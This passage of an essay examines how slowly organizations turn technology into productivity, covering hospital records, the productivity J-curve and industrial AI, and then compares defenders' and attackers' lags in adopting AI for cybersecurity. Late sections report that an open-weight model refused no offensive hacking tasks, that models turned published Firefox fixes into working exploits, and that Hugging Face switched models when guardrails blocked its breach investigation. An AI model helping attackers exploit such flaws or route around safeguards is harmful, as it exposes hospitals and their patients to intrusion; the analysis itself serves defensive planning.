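Hospitals are a closer comparison to defensive AI than warehouses are, because their computer systems exist partly to prevent harm, for instance by warning a doctor about a dangerous dose. In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (2014), David Dranove, Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein tracked operating costs at thousands of American hospitals from 1996 to 2009. They distinguished basic electronic records, such as a central store of clinical data, from advanced systems in which doctors enter their own orders and notes.

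Hospitals' costs rose at first when they adopted basic electronic records. In areas with many businesses that relied heavily on information technology, costs fell to about 3% below their earlier level within three years of adoption. Elsewhere, they were still as much as 4% above that level after six years. The researchers think hospitals in the first group did better because they could find technicians, consultants and staff nearby who had done this kind of work before.

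Dranove and colleagues compared each hospital with itself over time, as Damron did with cotton mills. Hospitals in technology centers might still have changed differently for other reasons. But if the explanation is right, hospitals need a complement that they cannot easily create with their own budgets. For example, a rural hospital may have the money to hire a specialist but find none within a hundred miles.

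The most alarming evidence on patient safety comes from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which introduced computerized ordering of drugs and tests in 2002. Yong Han and colleagues studied 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals for specialized care. Of those admitted in the 13 months before the change, 2.8% died, compared with 6.6% of those admitted in the five months after it. Staff had previously ordered drugs while a critically ill child was still on the way, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. At about the same time, the hospital also moved its drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy.

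Seattle's children's hospital later installed the same system. It prepared standard sets of intensive care orders in advance, so that doctors did not have to build each one on the screen while a child waited. Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues found no significant change in deaths there, with a rate of 4.2% before and 3.5% after. A before-and-after comparison at a single hospital is weak evidence, since the patients or the staff may have changed too. Still, the two hospitals had very different results with the same software, and doctors and nurses could describe exactly which steps in Pittsburgh had become slower. Software intended to protect patients may well have harmed them in Pittsburgh because the work around it was poorly organized.

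### Did good management do it all?

The obvious objection to the firm studies is that well-run firms may buy computers, reorganize and succeed without either change causing much of the success. In the warehouse example, suppose computers add 5 orders a day, reorganization adds 5, and combining them adds nothing extra. Suppose also that only the best managers make both changes, and that their warehouses would ship 15 more orders a day than the others even without the changes. An economist would then observe 100 orders with neither change, 105 with either one and 125 with both. The figure for both matches the one in the table, even though the two changes are not complementary here.

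*Computers and Economic Growth* conceded that causation was hard to prove, partly because a firm that sells more can afford more computers. Another early paper, *Information Technology as a Factor of Production* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt 1994), allowed each firm to have its own permanent level of productivity, which removes the effect of management as long as management stays the same. These differences between firms accounted for as much as half of the benefit that earlier studies had credited to computers, but the rest was still statistically significant.

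Comparing changes within a firm, as *Computing Productivity* did, accounts for permanent differences between firms in the same way. Neither method can isolate the effect of computers if a new chief executive buys them and fixes the sales department in the same year. The takeovers in Britain come closer to an experiment, but the new owner may also have improved several things at once.

A proper test would randomly assign some firms to get computers, some to reorganize, and some to do both. Nobody did this with large American companies, so the evidence for complementarity comes from several imperfect methods whose results agree in direction, and from cases such as MacroMed in which the mechanism was visible. That evidence is enough to believe that organization mattered, but it does not justify much confidence in any particular multiple, whether 5 or 12.

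### The gains that industries did not show

If computers made firms much more productive, output per worker should have grown faster in industries that bought a lot of them. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) tested this by comparing computers' share of investment with growth in output per worker across 387 American manufacturing industries between 1980 and 2009.

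Industries that invested heavily in computers pulled ahead by about 10% per decade for each standard deviation of extra computer investment, but nearly all of this came from the industries that made computers. Among the other 359 industries, the advantage peaked at a few percentage points in the late 1990s, shrank after 2001 and was gone by 2009. In a survey of 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools, across 120 industries, heavy users gained in output per worker during the 1980s and 1990s, and then the gains stopped.

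From the 1990s on, output in the industries that used computers heavily fell relative to other industries, and output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster. This is odd, because cheaper production should let an industry sell more. Official price indexes might have missed improvements in quality and so understated real output, but the money value of sales fell too.

One of their checks offers more support for a long delay. Investment in computers in 1977 and 1982 best predicted which industries gained in the 1990s, while investment in 2002 and 2007 predicted this worst. That is roughly the pattern we would expect if computers took more than a decade to pay off. But no measure predicted any gains in the 2000s, when the later investments should have started to pay off.

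Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure organization, so their results cannot rule out complementarity. An industry in which most firms bought computers and few reorganized would look much like the ten warehouses. Their simple comparison also did not adjust for imports, which were taking customers from many American manufacturers at the time. The researchers acknowledged that the gains may have been outside manufacturing. Their data do not cover retail and wholesale trade, where Bloom and colleagues found some of the largest effects.

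The Northwestern economist Robert Gordon had raised a similar doubt about the whole economy in 2000. He found that the productivity revival of the late 1990s was concentrated in making computers and telecommunications equipment, with some spillover into other durable goods. After he adjusted for the business boom, the remaining 88% of the economy showed no acceleration. Kevin Stiroh's 2002 industry study, however, found faster growth among heavy users of information technology, and later figures strengthened the case for a wider revival. Gordon's 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* therefore argues more narrowly that computers gave productivity one strong boost, from about 1994 to 2004.

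Mismeasurement can explain a productivity slowdown only if it has got worse. Enghin Atalay and colleagues found that a few computer-related industries produced nearly all measured growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity since 1987, according to a passage quoted in DeLong's *How Has U.S. Manufacturing Been Going Over the Past Generation?* (2025). Their conclusion, reproduced in himaginary's *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2025), puts the growth at 15% a year in computer making and over 11% in semiconductors between 1987 and 2009. They argue that the usual measures miss quality improvements and so understate what manufacturers achieved. Gordon, however, holds that statisticians missed more in the past than they do now, and the economist Larry Summers found this more persuasive than he had expected, according to Marginal Revolution's *Larry Summers reviews Robert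 Gordon* (2016).

The firm studies and the industry studies can both be right if some firms gained at the expense of others. A retailer with better software and better-organized stores may take customers from a nearby shop. Its output per worker rises while the other shop's falls, and the industry total barely changes. *Beyond computation* cites this step from private returns to economy-wide benefits as a reason the contribution of computers is hard to measure precisely. Defensive AI could present the same problem. If a well-protected bank merely diverts attackers to a less protected one, a study of banks would find that the protection works, even though customers as a whole would be no safer.

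## What does the productivity J-curve measure, and does it predict delay?

Accounts mostly omit intangible capital, both when firms build it and when they later use it to produce more. As a result, an economy's measured productivity growth is first lower than true growth and later higher. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because, on a graph, the error falls below zero and then rises above it.

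The productivity J-curve, whose mathematics the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out, measures how far official productivity figures depart from the true ones while firms build intangible capital. This gap could help explain the Solow paradox. The curve does not predict how long a defense will take to arrive, although people often cite it as a reason to expect powerful technologies to pay off slowly.

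### Two errors with opposite signs

Growth in total factor productivity is what remains of output growth after the contributions of capital and work. Let Y be recorded output, K recorded capital, H hours worked and A total factor productivity, and let a g before a letter mean its yearly growth rate. The shares of Y that go to the owners of capital and to workers are s_K and s_H. Then:

gA = gY − s_K × gK − s_H × gH

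Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital receives 30% of income. Capital accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and hours for 0.7, which leaves 1.1 points for productivity.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the intangible capital that accounts omit, and they add it twice. Firms produce new intangible capital, worth N, so their true output is Y + N. They also use the stock of intangible capital that they built earlier, U, as an input. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the unrecorded share of true output, N / (Y + N), and let s_U be what the stock earns, as a share of Y. True productivity growth, marked with a star, is then:

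gA* = (1 − η) × (gY − s_K × gK − s_H × gH − s_U × gU) + η × gN

Subtracting true growth from measured growth gives the error:

gA − gA* = η × (gA − gN) + (1 − η) × s_U × gU

This is their equation 6 in simpler notation. The first term, which comes from missing output, is negative whenever investment in intangible capital grows faster than measured productivity, as it usually does when a technology is new. The second term, which comes from a missing input, is positive whenever the hidden stock is growing, because the ordinary method credits productivity with goods that the stock helped to make.

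The invented figures below show how the balance can shift.

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded share of true output (η) | 5% | 5% |
| Growth of intangible investment (gN) | 20% | 3% |
| Earnings of the hidden stock (s_U) | 2% | 8% |
| Growth of the hidden stock (gU) | 25% | 7% |
| Error from missing output | −0.95 points | −0.05 points |
| Error from the missing input | +0.48 points | +0.53 points |
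| Measured productivity growth | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| True productivity growth | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Anyone looking only at the measured figures would see growth double, although true growth never changed.

### A security team rebuilds its work

Ten analysts at a company clear 1,000 security alerts a week, or 100 each. The company buys an AI system that can investigate alerts, and three of the analysts stop clearing alerts so they can integrate it. They connect it to the company's records, write rules for when it may lock an account, and check its results against old cases. The other seven clear 840 alerts a week, or 120 each, because the half-finished system merges duplicates. The company still pays ten analysts, so measured output per analyst falls from 100 to 84. Once the system is working, all ten go back to alerts and clear 2,000 a week.

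To find true output, the company has to value the integration work. It can do this by counting the alerts the three analysts would otherwise have cleared, which is 300 a week. True output during the integration is then 840 + 300 = 1,140 alerts a week, or 114 per analyst. If the work takes 20 weeks, the team has built an asset worth 6,000 alerts. Suppose the asset lasts 100 weeks before the team has to rebuild it. Ignoring interest, it loses value equal to 60 alerts a week, so when the team clears 2,000 alerts a week afterwards, its true output is 1,940.

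| | Measured output per analyst | Output per analyst with the hidden asset counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| During integration | 84 | 114 |
| After | 200 | 194 |

The records first show a 16% fall, when there was actually a 14% rise. They then show a 138% rise, when the true rise was 70%. Over the whole period the two columns nearly agree because the errors mostly cancel out.

A manager can use the 114 to judge whether the three analysts wasted their time, but it doesn't measure how safe the company was that month. The J-curve model counts building an asset as output from the first day, while a defensive asset protects nobody until it works. The team cleared 160 fewer alerts a week for 20 weeks, 3,200 in all, and an intruder behind one of them could get in however valuable the unfinished system was.

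The figure of 300 also depends on the project succeeding. If the system never works, the three analysts have built nothing useful and the measured fall to 84 was accurate. The weekly records would look the same in either case.

### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used market values to tell the two cases apart, by the same reasoning as the earlier stock-market study of computers. They compared the market value of American public companies from 1962 to 2017 with the companies' recorded assets. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value. Each dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) spending was associated with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on what else they controlled for. If investors pay two dollars for each recorded dollar of R&D, that implies the company also has one dollar of unrecorded assets.

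They had no similar company-level data for computers and software. Here they took the earlier study's figure of about $12 and rounded it down to 10. That assumes nine unrecorded dollars for each recorded one. They also had to simplify the formula, since nobody can observe the growth of the hidden stock. If it grows as fast as recorded capital, and if statisticians work out capital's share of income as whatever wages leave over, the adjustment becomes:

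gA* = (1 − η) × gA + η × (gN − gK)

On this basis, adjusted total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004. By the end of 2017 it was 15.9% above, which the published version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues links to computer hardware and software. Most of this comes from software, with an adjustment of more than 12%, compared with about 3% for hardware. These estimates shrink if the true multiplier is below 10, so they are better evidence that the stock of hidden capital is large than of its exact size.

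Firms also build a lot of hidden capital alongside R&D, but adjusting for it lowered estimated productivity in 2017 by only 1.6%. Firms have invested in R&D at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel. The error therefore depends on how quickly investment is speeding up as well as on how much hidden capital there is.

The adjustment also fails to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. Official productivity growth fell by 1.23 percentage points, from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. With a constant multiplier, adjusted growth fell by 1.49 points, from 2.20% to 0.71%. The adjusted decline is slightly larger because hidden investment was greater in the earlier period, relative to what the official figures captured.

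For AI, they could only calculate how much unrecorded investment it would take to explain the slowdown in output growth. Growth in 2010–2017 was 0.55 percentage points a year lower than in 2000–2007, which came to about $107 billion in 2017. Companies had recorded $26 billion to $39 billion of AI investment in 2016. Explaining the whole gap would have taken $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar. They thought this was plausible for 2017, given the estimates for computers, but AI spending in earlier years had been too small to explain much. They concluded that the effects were small but growing. The calculation is not evidence that companies made the unrecorded investment.

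The stock-market method has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It cannot detect intangible capital unconnected to anything on record, such as a routine that staff develop without buying equipment. It also depends on the market valuing firms correctly. The inventors' yearly estimates for R&D varied a great deal, and some of that variation may reflect investors' moods.

### Mismeasurement without delay, and delay without mismeasurement

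The equations do not specify how long the early phase lasts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that the framework does not mathematically imply any general pattern over time. They base the J shape on the economic argument that a new technology starts with no hidden stock, so firms must produce one before they can use it. They leave the timing of the investment to future research, but suggest that it may vary with interest rates, since low rates favor projects that take longer to pay off.

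Past delays also varied too much to give a standard length. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to raise American productivity growth, while the slump after the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine lasted about 25 years. As the record of electrification showed, these periods also include years when the technology was too expensive or did not suit the job.

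Software shows that productivity can be mismeasured long after a technology becomes useful. By the model's estimates, software entered the early phase of its J-curve in the 1990s and was still there in 2017. During those years, firms were already getting good service from their old systems while spending ever more on new ones, and the growth in spending sustained the measurement error.

A long delay can also occur without a J-curve error. Suppose a hospital takes 491 days to update an infusion pump because nobody has got round to it. Patients go without the fix for all that time, but the hospital's productivity figures contain no J-curve error because it has diverted no staff and built no hidden asset.

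Even the depth of the dip is a poor guide to the length of the delay. The security team's integration took three analysts 20 weeks, or 60 analyst-weeks. If the work can be split without loss, six analysts could finish it in ten weeks. The remaining four would clear 480 alerts a week, so measured output across all ten would fall to 48 per analyst instead of 84. Over 20 weeks, the faster team would clear 24,800 alerts and the slower one 16,800, provided that enough alerts were waiting. The faster team would therefore have the deeper dip but the shorter deployment lag. It would also be in more danger during the first ten weeks because it would clear fewer alerts, which may be a good reason to go slowly.

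In the notation of the earlier sections, a defense arrives at C + L. The J-curve describes how measured productivity changes during L and for some time afterwards. To estimate L itself, a planner needs to know how much work the integration takes, how many people can do it, and which steps can't start until others finish.

Defenders would also have trouble applying the model to themselves, because its method needs a market price and a useful measure of output. Many public hospitals and volunteer software projects have no shares for investors to value. When a company does have shares, investors see little sign of a successful defense. If the company stops a break-in that would have cost it $5 million, its revenue is the same as in a year when nobody attacked, so a well-protected firm and a lucky one can report identical results for years.

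Counting alerts does not solve this, since a team can clear more of them by reading them less carefully. A better check would be to stage break-ins before, during and after the integration, and record how many the team catches and how quickly. If the team catches no more after a year than before, its managers have little reason to call the year's low output an investment.

### Factories that adopted AI

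The best business-level evidence on AI comes from American manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2021. Their main sample covers about 28,500 factories. The AI was mostly software that learns from data to make predictions, such as a camera system that spots defects, and it came before today's general models. About 23% of factories used any AI.

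The researchers scored each factory on an index of AI use and compared factories, allowing for differences in size, industry, equipment, management practices and other software. Total factor productivity was 1.33% lower in factories that scored one standard deviation higher on the index. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, which is evidence against the explanation that struggling factories turn to AI for help.

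A second method gave a far larger loss, about 44% for each standard deviation of AI use. The survey asked managers what had held back their use of AI, and some named a lack of AI expertise. Factories without this complaint used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and produced about 6% less per worker. The method assumes that the complaint is connected with productivity only through AI use, so it attributes the whole 6% to this small difference. That implies a much larger loss for a full standard deviation, and the 44% is this loss after allowing for equipment.

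The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. This method magnifies any other difference between the two groups about twelvefold. For example, managers who know little about AI might not realize that they lack expertise, and they might run worse factories for other reasons. The researchers checked factories that make small custom orders and factories that belong to single-site firms, where the complaint had no clear link with AI use. They found no clear link between the complaint and productivity there either, which supports the method. But the 44% applies only to factories that would have adopted AI if they had the expertise and not otherwise, about 3% of the sample.

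An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues reported a loss of 60 percentage points. This is probably close to the same estimate as the later 44%, which comes from a coefficient of −0.587 on a logarithmic scale.

A third comparison followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. For each standard deviation of AI use, productivity fell by about 2% from the same firm's earlier level. From 2017 to 2021, the early adopters that survived grew faster than other firms. One standard deviation of AI use went with 0.8% more employment growth over the four years and 0.3% more growth in output per worker. The measures are not identical, but the later gain in productivity looks much smaller than the earlier loss. Younger factories did better, gaining roughly 2%.

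McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)". Factories that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Factories more than 25 years old bore most of the losses. Many of them abandoned practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Abandoning them accounts for about half of the older factories' loss, although the estimate in the April draft was a third. A security team could make the same mistake by dropping the morning meeting where analysts compare odd cases, because the new system now writes a summary.

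These results support the idea that adopting AI can make an organization worse before it makes it better, but they do not show how long that takes. The researchers did not know what year each firm adopted AI, so they could not tell when losses turned into gains. The figures for later growth also leave out firms that closed, which probably makes the recovery look better than it was.

### Are the gains visible in 2026?

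By 2026, American companies were spending enough on AI to affect national output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The figure is low because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings it to 0.6%. Both are effects of spending, and building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it well. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

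Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI had so far had only a small effect on overall productivity growth. They attributed the pickup in growth in recent years mostly to factors that predated generative AI. They did most of this work in June. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI, while figures for output and employment showed few signs of a broad change.

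The J-curve method infers intangible investment from high share prices, so it would count part of that gap as hidden capital. But investors may be too optimistic. They may also be valuing the future profits of a few companies that sell chips and models, which is different from a hospital or factory having reorganized its work.

*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quoted two economists who gave nearly opposite accounts that summer. Furman said that output per hour had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. The rate in the 2010s was about 1.5% a year, according to EIG, an American research group. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD replied that the growth in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity, the output produced by a given amount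 of labor and equipment, and that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

Both sets of figures could be right, because giving workers more equipment raises output per hour, while total factor productivity subtracts the equipment's contribution. A J-curve could also make Mihov's figure too low. Suppose unrecorded AI investment is 1% of true output and grows by 40% a year, while recorded capital grows by 3% and measured productivity falls by 0.2%. The simplified formula then puts true productivity growth at 0.99 × (−0.2) + 0.01 × (40 − 3), or about 0.2%.

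However, nobody has measured that 1% or that 40%, and Mihov's figure would also be consistent with AI having done little for productivity so far. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis raised the same difficulty in its *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, asking whether the statistics are missing the effects or the effects have yet to happen.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, used survey evidence to study AI in American firms. Most of the firms used AI, though not deeply. Executives reported that it had raised productivity and expected further gains, but measured gains were smaller than perceived ones. That gap could reflect unmeasured investment or the executives' enthusiasm.

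Furman sorts firms into three groups. Some have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have not yet succeeded. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Furman expects the first group to recover, which researchers can check by following the same firms for several years. If those firms still produce less per hour in 2030 than they did before they adopted AI, it will be hard to keep calling their losses an investment.

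## Do defenders carry adjustment costs that attackers escape?

While staff are still learning to use AI, a factory loses some output, but a security team may let an intruder in. The danger depends on how soon attackers can use similar AI, and they may have much less to learn.

### What a defender has to build

Most large organizations record logins, file transfers and network traffic in separate systems, and somebody has to connect these logs before a model can trace an intruder across them. The model also needs an inventory of the organization's machines, the software on each, and the people who depend on them.

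Equifax, an American credit reporting company, had no reliable inventory of its computer systems in 2017. On March 6 the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw in it. Equifax's staff installed the fix within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Chinese state attackers got in through that application on May 13, and Equifax did not notice until July 30. By then they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone suggest that AI could have found the forgotten server by examining network traffic. But ordinary software could have kept track of the server too, and the company's own audit had recommended an accurate inventory years earlier.

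Equifax also had nobody with the authority to carry out the audit's recommendations. One executive ran security, another ran IT, and their staffs communicated badly. AI makes authority more important, because a model that detects a suspicious login at 3 a.m. is no help unless it or somebody on duty is allowed to lock the account. In a hospital, locking a surgeon's account could disrupt care. Managers therefore have to decide in advance which accounts and machines the system can cut off by itself, which ones require a phone call first, and who is responsible for mistakes.

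The organization then has to validate the system by checking that it works on its own network and with its own staff. Epic's sepsis-warning tool, for example, did much worse in hospitals than in internal tests. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 stays at their own hospital. It raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed most of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and staff who see that many false alarms will be tempted to stop checking. Even a hospital running the tool on every ward could have missed these problems until it compared the alerts with its patients' records.

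Validating a security system is harder because attackers, unlike bacteria, study the alert rules. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this adaptation mathematically. The more a defender relies on a detector, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it, so the detector becomes less effective as attackers adapt. A security team therefore has to repeat its validation for as long as it uses the system.

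Trained staff have to read the alerts and overrule the system when it is wrong. In the UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 19% of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Specialists are scarce, and spending more does not quickly add to their number when every organization wants them at once. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to break-ins were strained after a run of critical flaws in October. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to fix things.

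Buying the system takes time as well. Security logs often contain personal information, so a hospital's lawyers have to decide whether a supplier may process them. They also have to settle who pays if the system shuts down the wrong machine. Even after the purchase, the supplier's safety rules can block defensive work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, needed help investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, but guardrails meant to stop attackers blocked its requests to leading American models. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

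### Why attackers can start sooner

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organizations have to adapt to it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that this argument does not apply to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labor market but was much more worried about attacks. They base their own optimism about misuse instead on the advantages that defenders have and on what society can do to withstand attacks.

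Attackers can adopt AI quickly largely because they lose little when it fails. A criminal who tries a new model on a thousand clinics and fails at 990 still has ten victims. A hospital whose new system wrongly disconnects ten machines out of a thousand may have injured a patient. The criminal can therefore skip most of the validation and test the model on victims' networks. The criminal also doesn't need a lawyer's approval or have to keep a ward open.

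Bono assumes, without measuring it, that the attacker's fixed cost of adopting AI is about zero today, since anyone can download capable models and ready-made attack tools. The equations also give the defender no fixed cost, so they cannot show how much a difference in adjustment costs matters. Bono describes that difference only in words, arguing that defenders have to turn each flaw they find into a safe change while keeping systems running and compatible.

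Refusals do little to slow an attacker who uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The argument is more convincing about harm than about profit. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which investigators attributed to North Korea, locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom for each. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses at more than $4 billion and the ransom payments at only about $250,000.

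Both disease defense and biological attacks require more complementary investment than their counterparts in software. Suppose a model could recognize a dangerous new virus from its genetic sequence. Somebody would still have to collect samples from patients or sewage, a laboratory would have to sequence them, and officials would need the power to order tests or close a ward. A better model would do little to speed up the sampling. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker, meanwhile, must obtain materials, get access to specialized equipment, and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. The difference in adjustment costs between attackers and defenders may therefore be smaller than it is in software. Defenders could still be at a disadvantage, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense has the advantage in biosecurity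 and that AI may increase it.

### Organizations that had little reason to spend

Many organizations have not started on this work because, until recently, neglecting security was often a sensible choice. Murphy and Stone base their argument about trailing-edge organizations on the observation that, before AI, there were far more vulnerable organizations than attacks. People had to choose each target, find a way in, and work through a network that differed from the last one. Few people had the skills, and many who did could earn a good living writing software legally. Attackers also risked arrest, and some governments restrained their own hackers to avoid diplomatic trouble.

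Suppose breaking into a small clinic costs $20,000 in skilled labor, succeeds one time in ten, and brings in $100,000 when it does. The average return is $10,000, less than the labor costs, so a rational criminal leaves the clinic alone. If the clinic has a 1% chance each year of an intrusion that would cost it $500,000, its expected loss is $5,000 a year, and it would be foolish to spend $50,000 a year on prevention.

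Now suppose AI cuts the cost of the attack to $2,000. The average return is still $10,000, so the criminal makes an average of $8,000 per attempt, and the clinic becomes a target although nothing about its network has changed. If its yearly chance of an intrusion rises to 20%, its expected loss becomes $100,000, so spending the $50,000 is worthwhile.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheaper by doing work that used to require a skilled person, which also lets people with little training attempt them. They expect fewer arrests, since investigators often identify culprits from human habits such as reused code and working hours. Attacks should also come sooner after a flaw becomes public. One of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, using the published descriptions and the software's revision history. A slow organization that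 caught up with today's good defenders might therefore still be too slow.

Many of these organizations will spend more as attacks increase, but usually after an attack has succeeded. If a wave of attacks hits many of them together, they will compete for the same few specialists. The work also takes years. Equifax had spent two years on a security plan before the breach without reaching several of its main goals. Much of the damage falls on customers whose data the attackers steal, so a company looking only at its own losses will spend too little even if it estimates them correctly.

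AI will help these organizations, but unevenly. Tools that review code can work almost anywhere because programmers use fairly few languages, and customers benefit when their suppliers use these tools. Tools that list machines or watch a network have to be fitted to each organization's mix of equipment, and this fitting is the part of AI defense most like rearranging a factory.

Murphy and Stone infer managers' reasoning from how little the managers spend, but ignorance could explain the low spending too. Their main case, the Equifax breach, also fits the theory poorly. It shows how slowly an organization can fix known problems. But Equifax was a large company with obviously valuable data, and a state attacked it before AI had made attacks cheap, so the breach doesn't show whether small clinics are now worth attacking. If they are, cheaper attacks will give managers a motive to spend before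 they have the inventory, staff or authority to spend well.

### Counting the months

The length of time for which attackers have the advantage can be written as a subtraction:

exposure = defender's deployment lag − attacker's lag

The defender's lag and the attacker's lag both start on the day a model first has the capability. The attacker's lag is the time it takes to get hold of a similar capability and put it to use. If the defender's lag is shorter, the defense is ready first.

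In October 2026, Barry estimated the first part of the attacker's lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If attackers use such a model on the day it comes out, a hospital that needs twelve months from the closed models' release to get its defense working is exposed for five to six months.

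The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a separate estimate in July, using 70 short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The table applies several assumptions to the same hospital.

| How attackers get the capability | Attacker's lag | Hospital's exposure |
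|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, Epoch AI's estimate | 6–7 months | 5–6 months |
| Open-weight model, AISI's July 2026 estimate | 4–7 months | 5–8 months |
| Open-weight model, AISI's estimate for most of 2025 | 6–10 months | 2–6 months |
| Open-weight model, Epoch AI's estimate, plus three months to learn to use it | 9–10 months | 2–3 months |
| Misuse of a closed model from its first day | 0 months | 12 months |

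The hospital did nothing differently between the 2025 row and the July 2026 row. Its exposure grew because open-weight models were catching up faster.

Tests may also make attackers look faster than they are. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an attacker on a well-defended network could need longer. But the subtraction treats each capability as a single event, while models keep improving. A hospital that is always twelve months behind, facing attackers who are always six months behind, stays at risk after half a year because attackers will usually have the next capability by the time the hospital has caught up with the last one.

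Users can be seriously exposed even when the defender is quick, because an attack may be ready before the update ships. Developers of the Firefox browser publish some security fixes in its open-source code before the corrected version reaches users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

None of these figures measures actual harm. A hospital may also be able to stop a very capable attacker with a simple step, such as taking an old scanner off the internet.

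The twelve-month figure is invented, and surveys offer little to replace it. The World Economic Forum results in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come from 409 respondents in 57 countries, but they record how well prepared people felt for attacks on critical infrastructure and do not measure AI adoption.

In a 2026 survey by Ivanti, which sells security software, only 30% of respondents said their organization was well prepared for current attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are moving at machine speed, defenders are still in meetings*. Many security professionals said their teams underused AI tools because the tools were hard to integrate or staff did not trust them. These obstacles fit the list of complements, but the article gives no adoption rate and does not define adoption, so a team with one trial project could count the same as a team that relies on AI every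 night.

The respondents also agreed that attackers adopt AI faster, but they are not well placed to know because they see only the attacks that reach them, not the criminals who gave up. A company that sells security software also benefits when its customers believe they are behind attackers.

### What attackers have to organize

Criminal groups have staffing problems too. Murphy and Stone mention Conti, a ransomware gang that advertised jobs requiring considerable knowledge and training. They also cite Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND, who found in 2017 that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. With AI, Luong did this for the Java flaw in two hours. Comparing one case with an average is rough, but it suggests that AI is reducing attackers' need for skilled labor, a need that used to protect everyone else.

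Military attackers have more to arrange than criminals do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows. An operation like that also requires intelligence about the target and approval from commanders and lawyers. A state that wants to damage one particular machine without being caught can tolerate fewer failures than a criminal who can try a thousand clinics.

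Attackers often move slowly once they are inside a system. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that they do this to avoid setting off alerts, and that defenders can slow them further by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers or locking accounts. These measures may give even a defender with mediocre AI more time to respond, if someone reads the alerts.

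Defenders also know more about their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers and similar tools, which for years have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who had deeper access to the systems under test and paid for much of the work. This is good evidence that a powerful, widely available tool for finding flaws need not favor attackers.

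It is better evidence about software companies than about hospitals, though. A hospital rarely has the source code for its scanners' software, so the supplier has most of this advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

### When does more spending favor defense?

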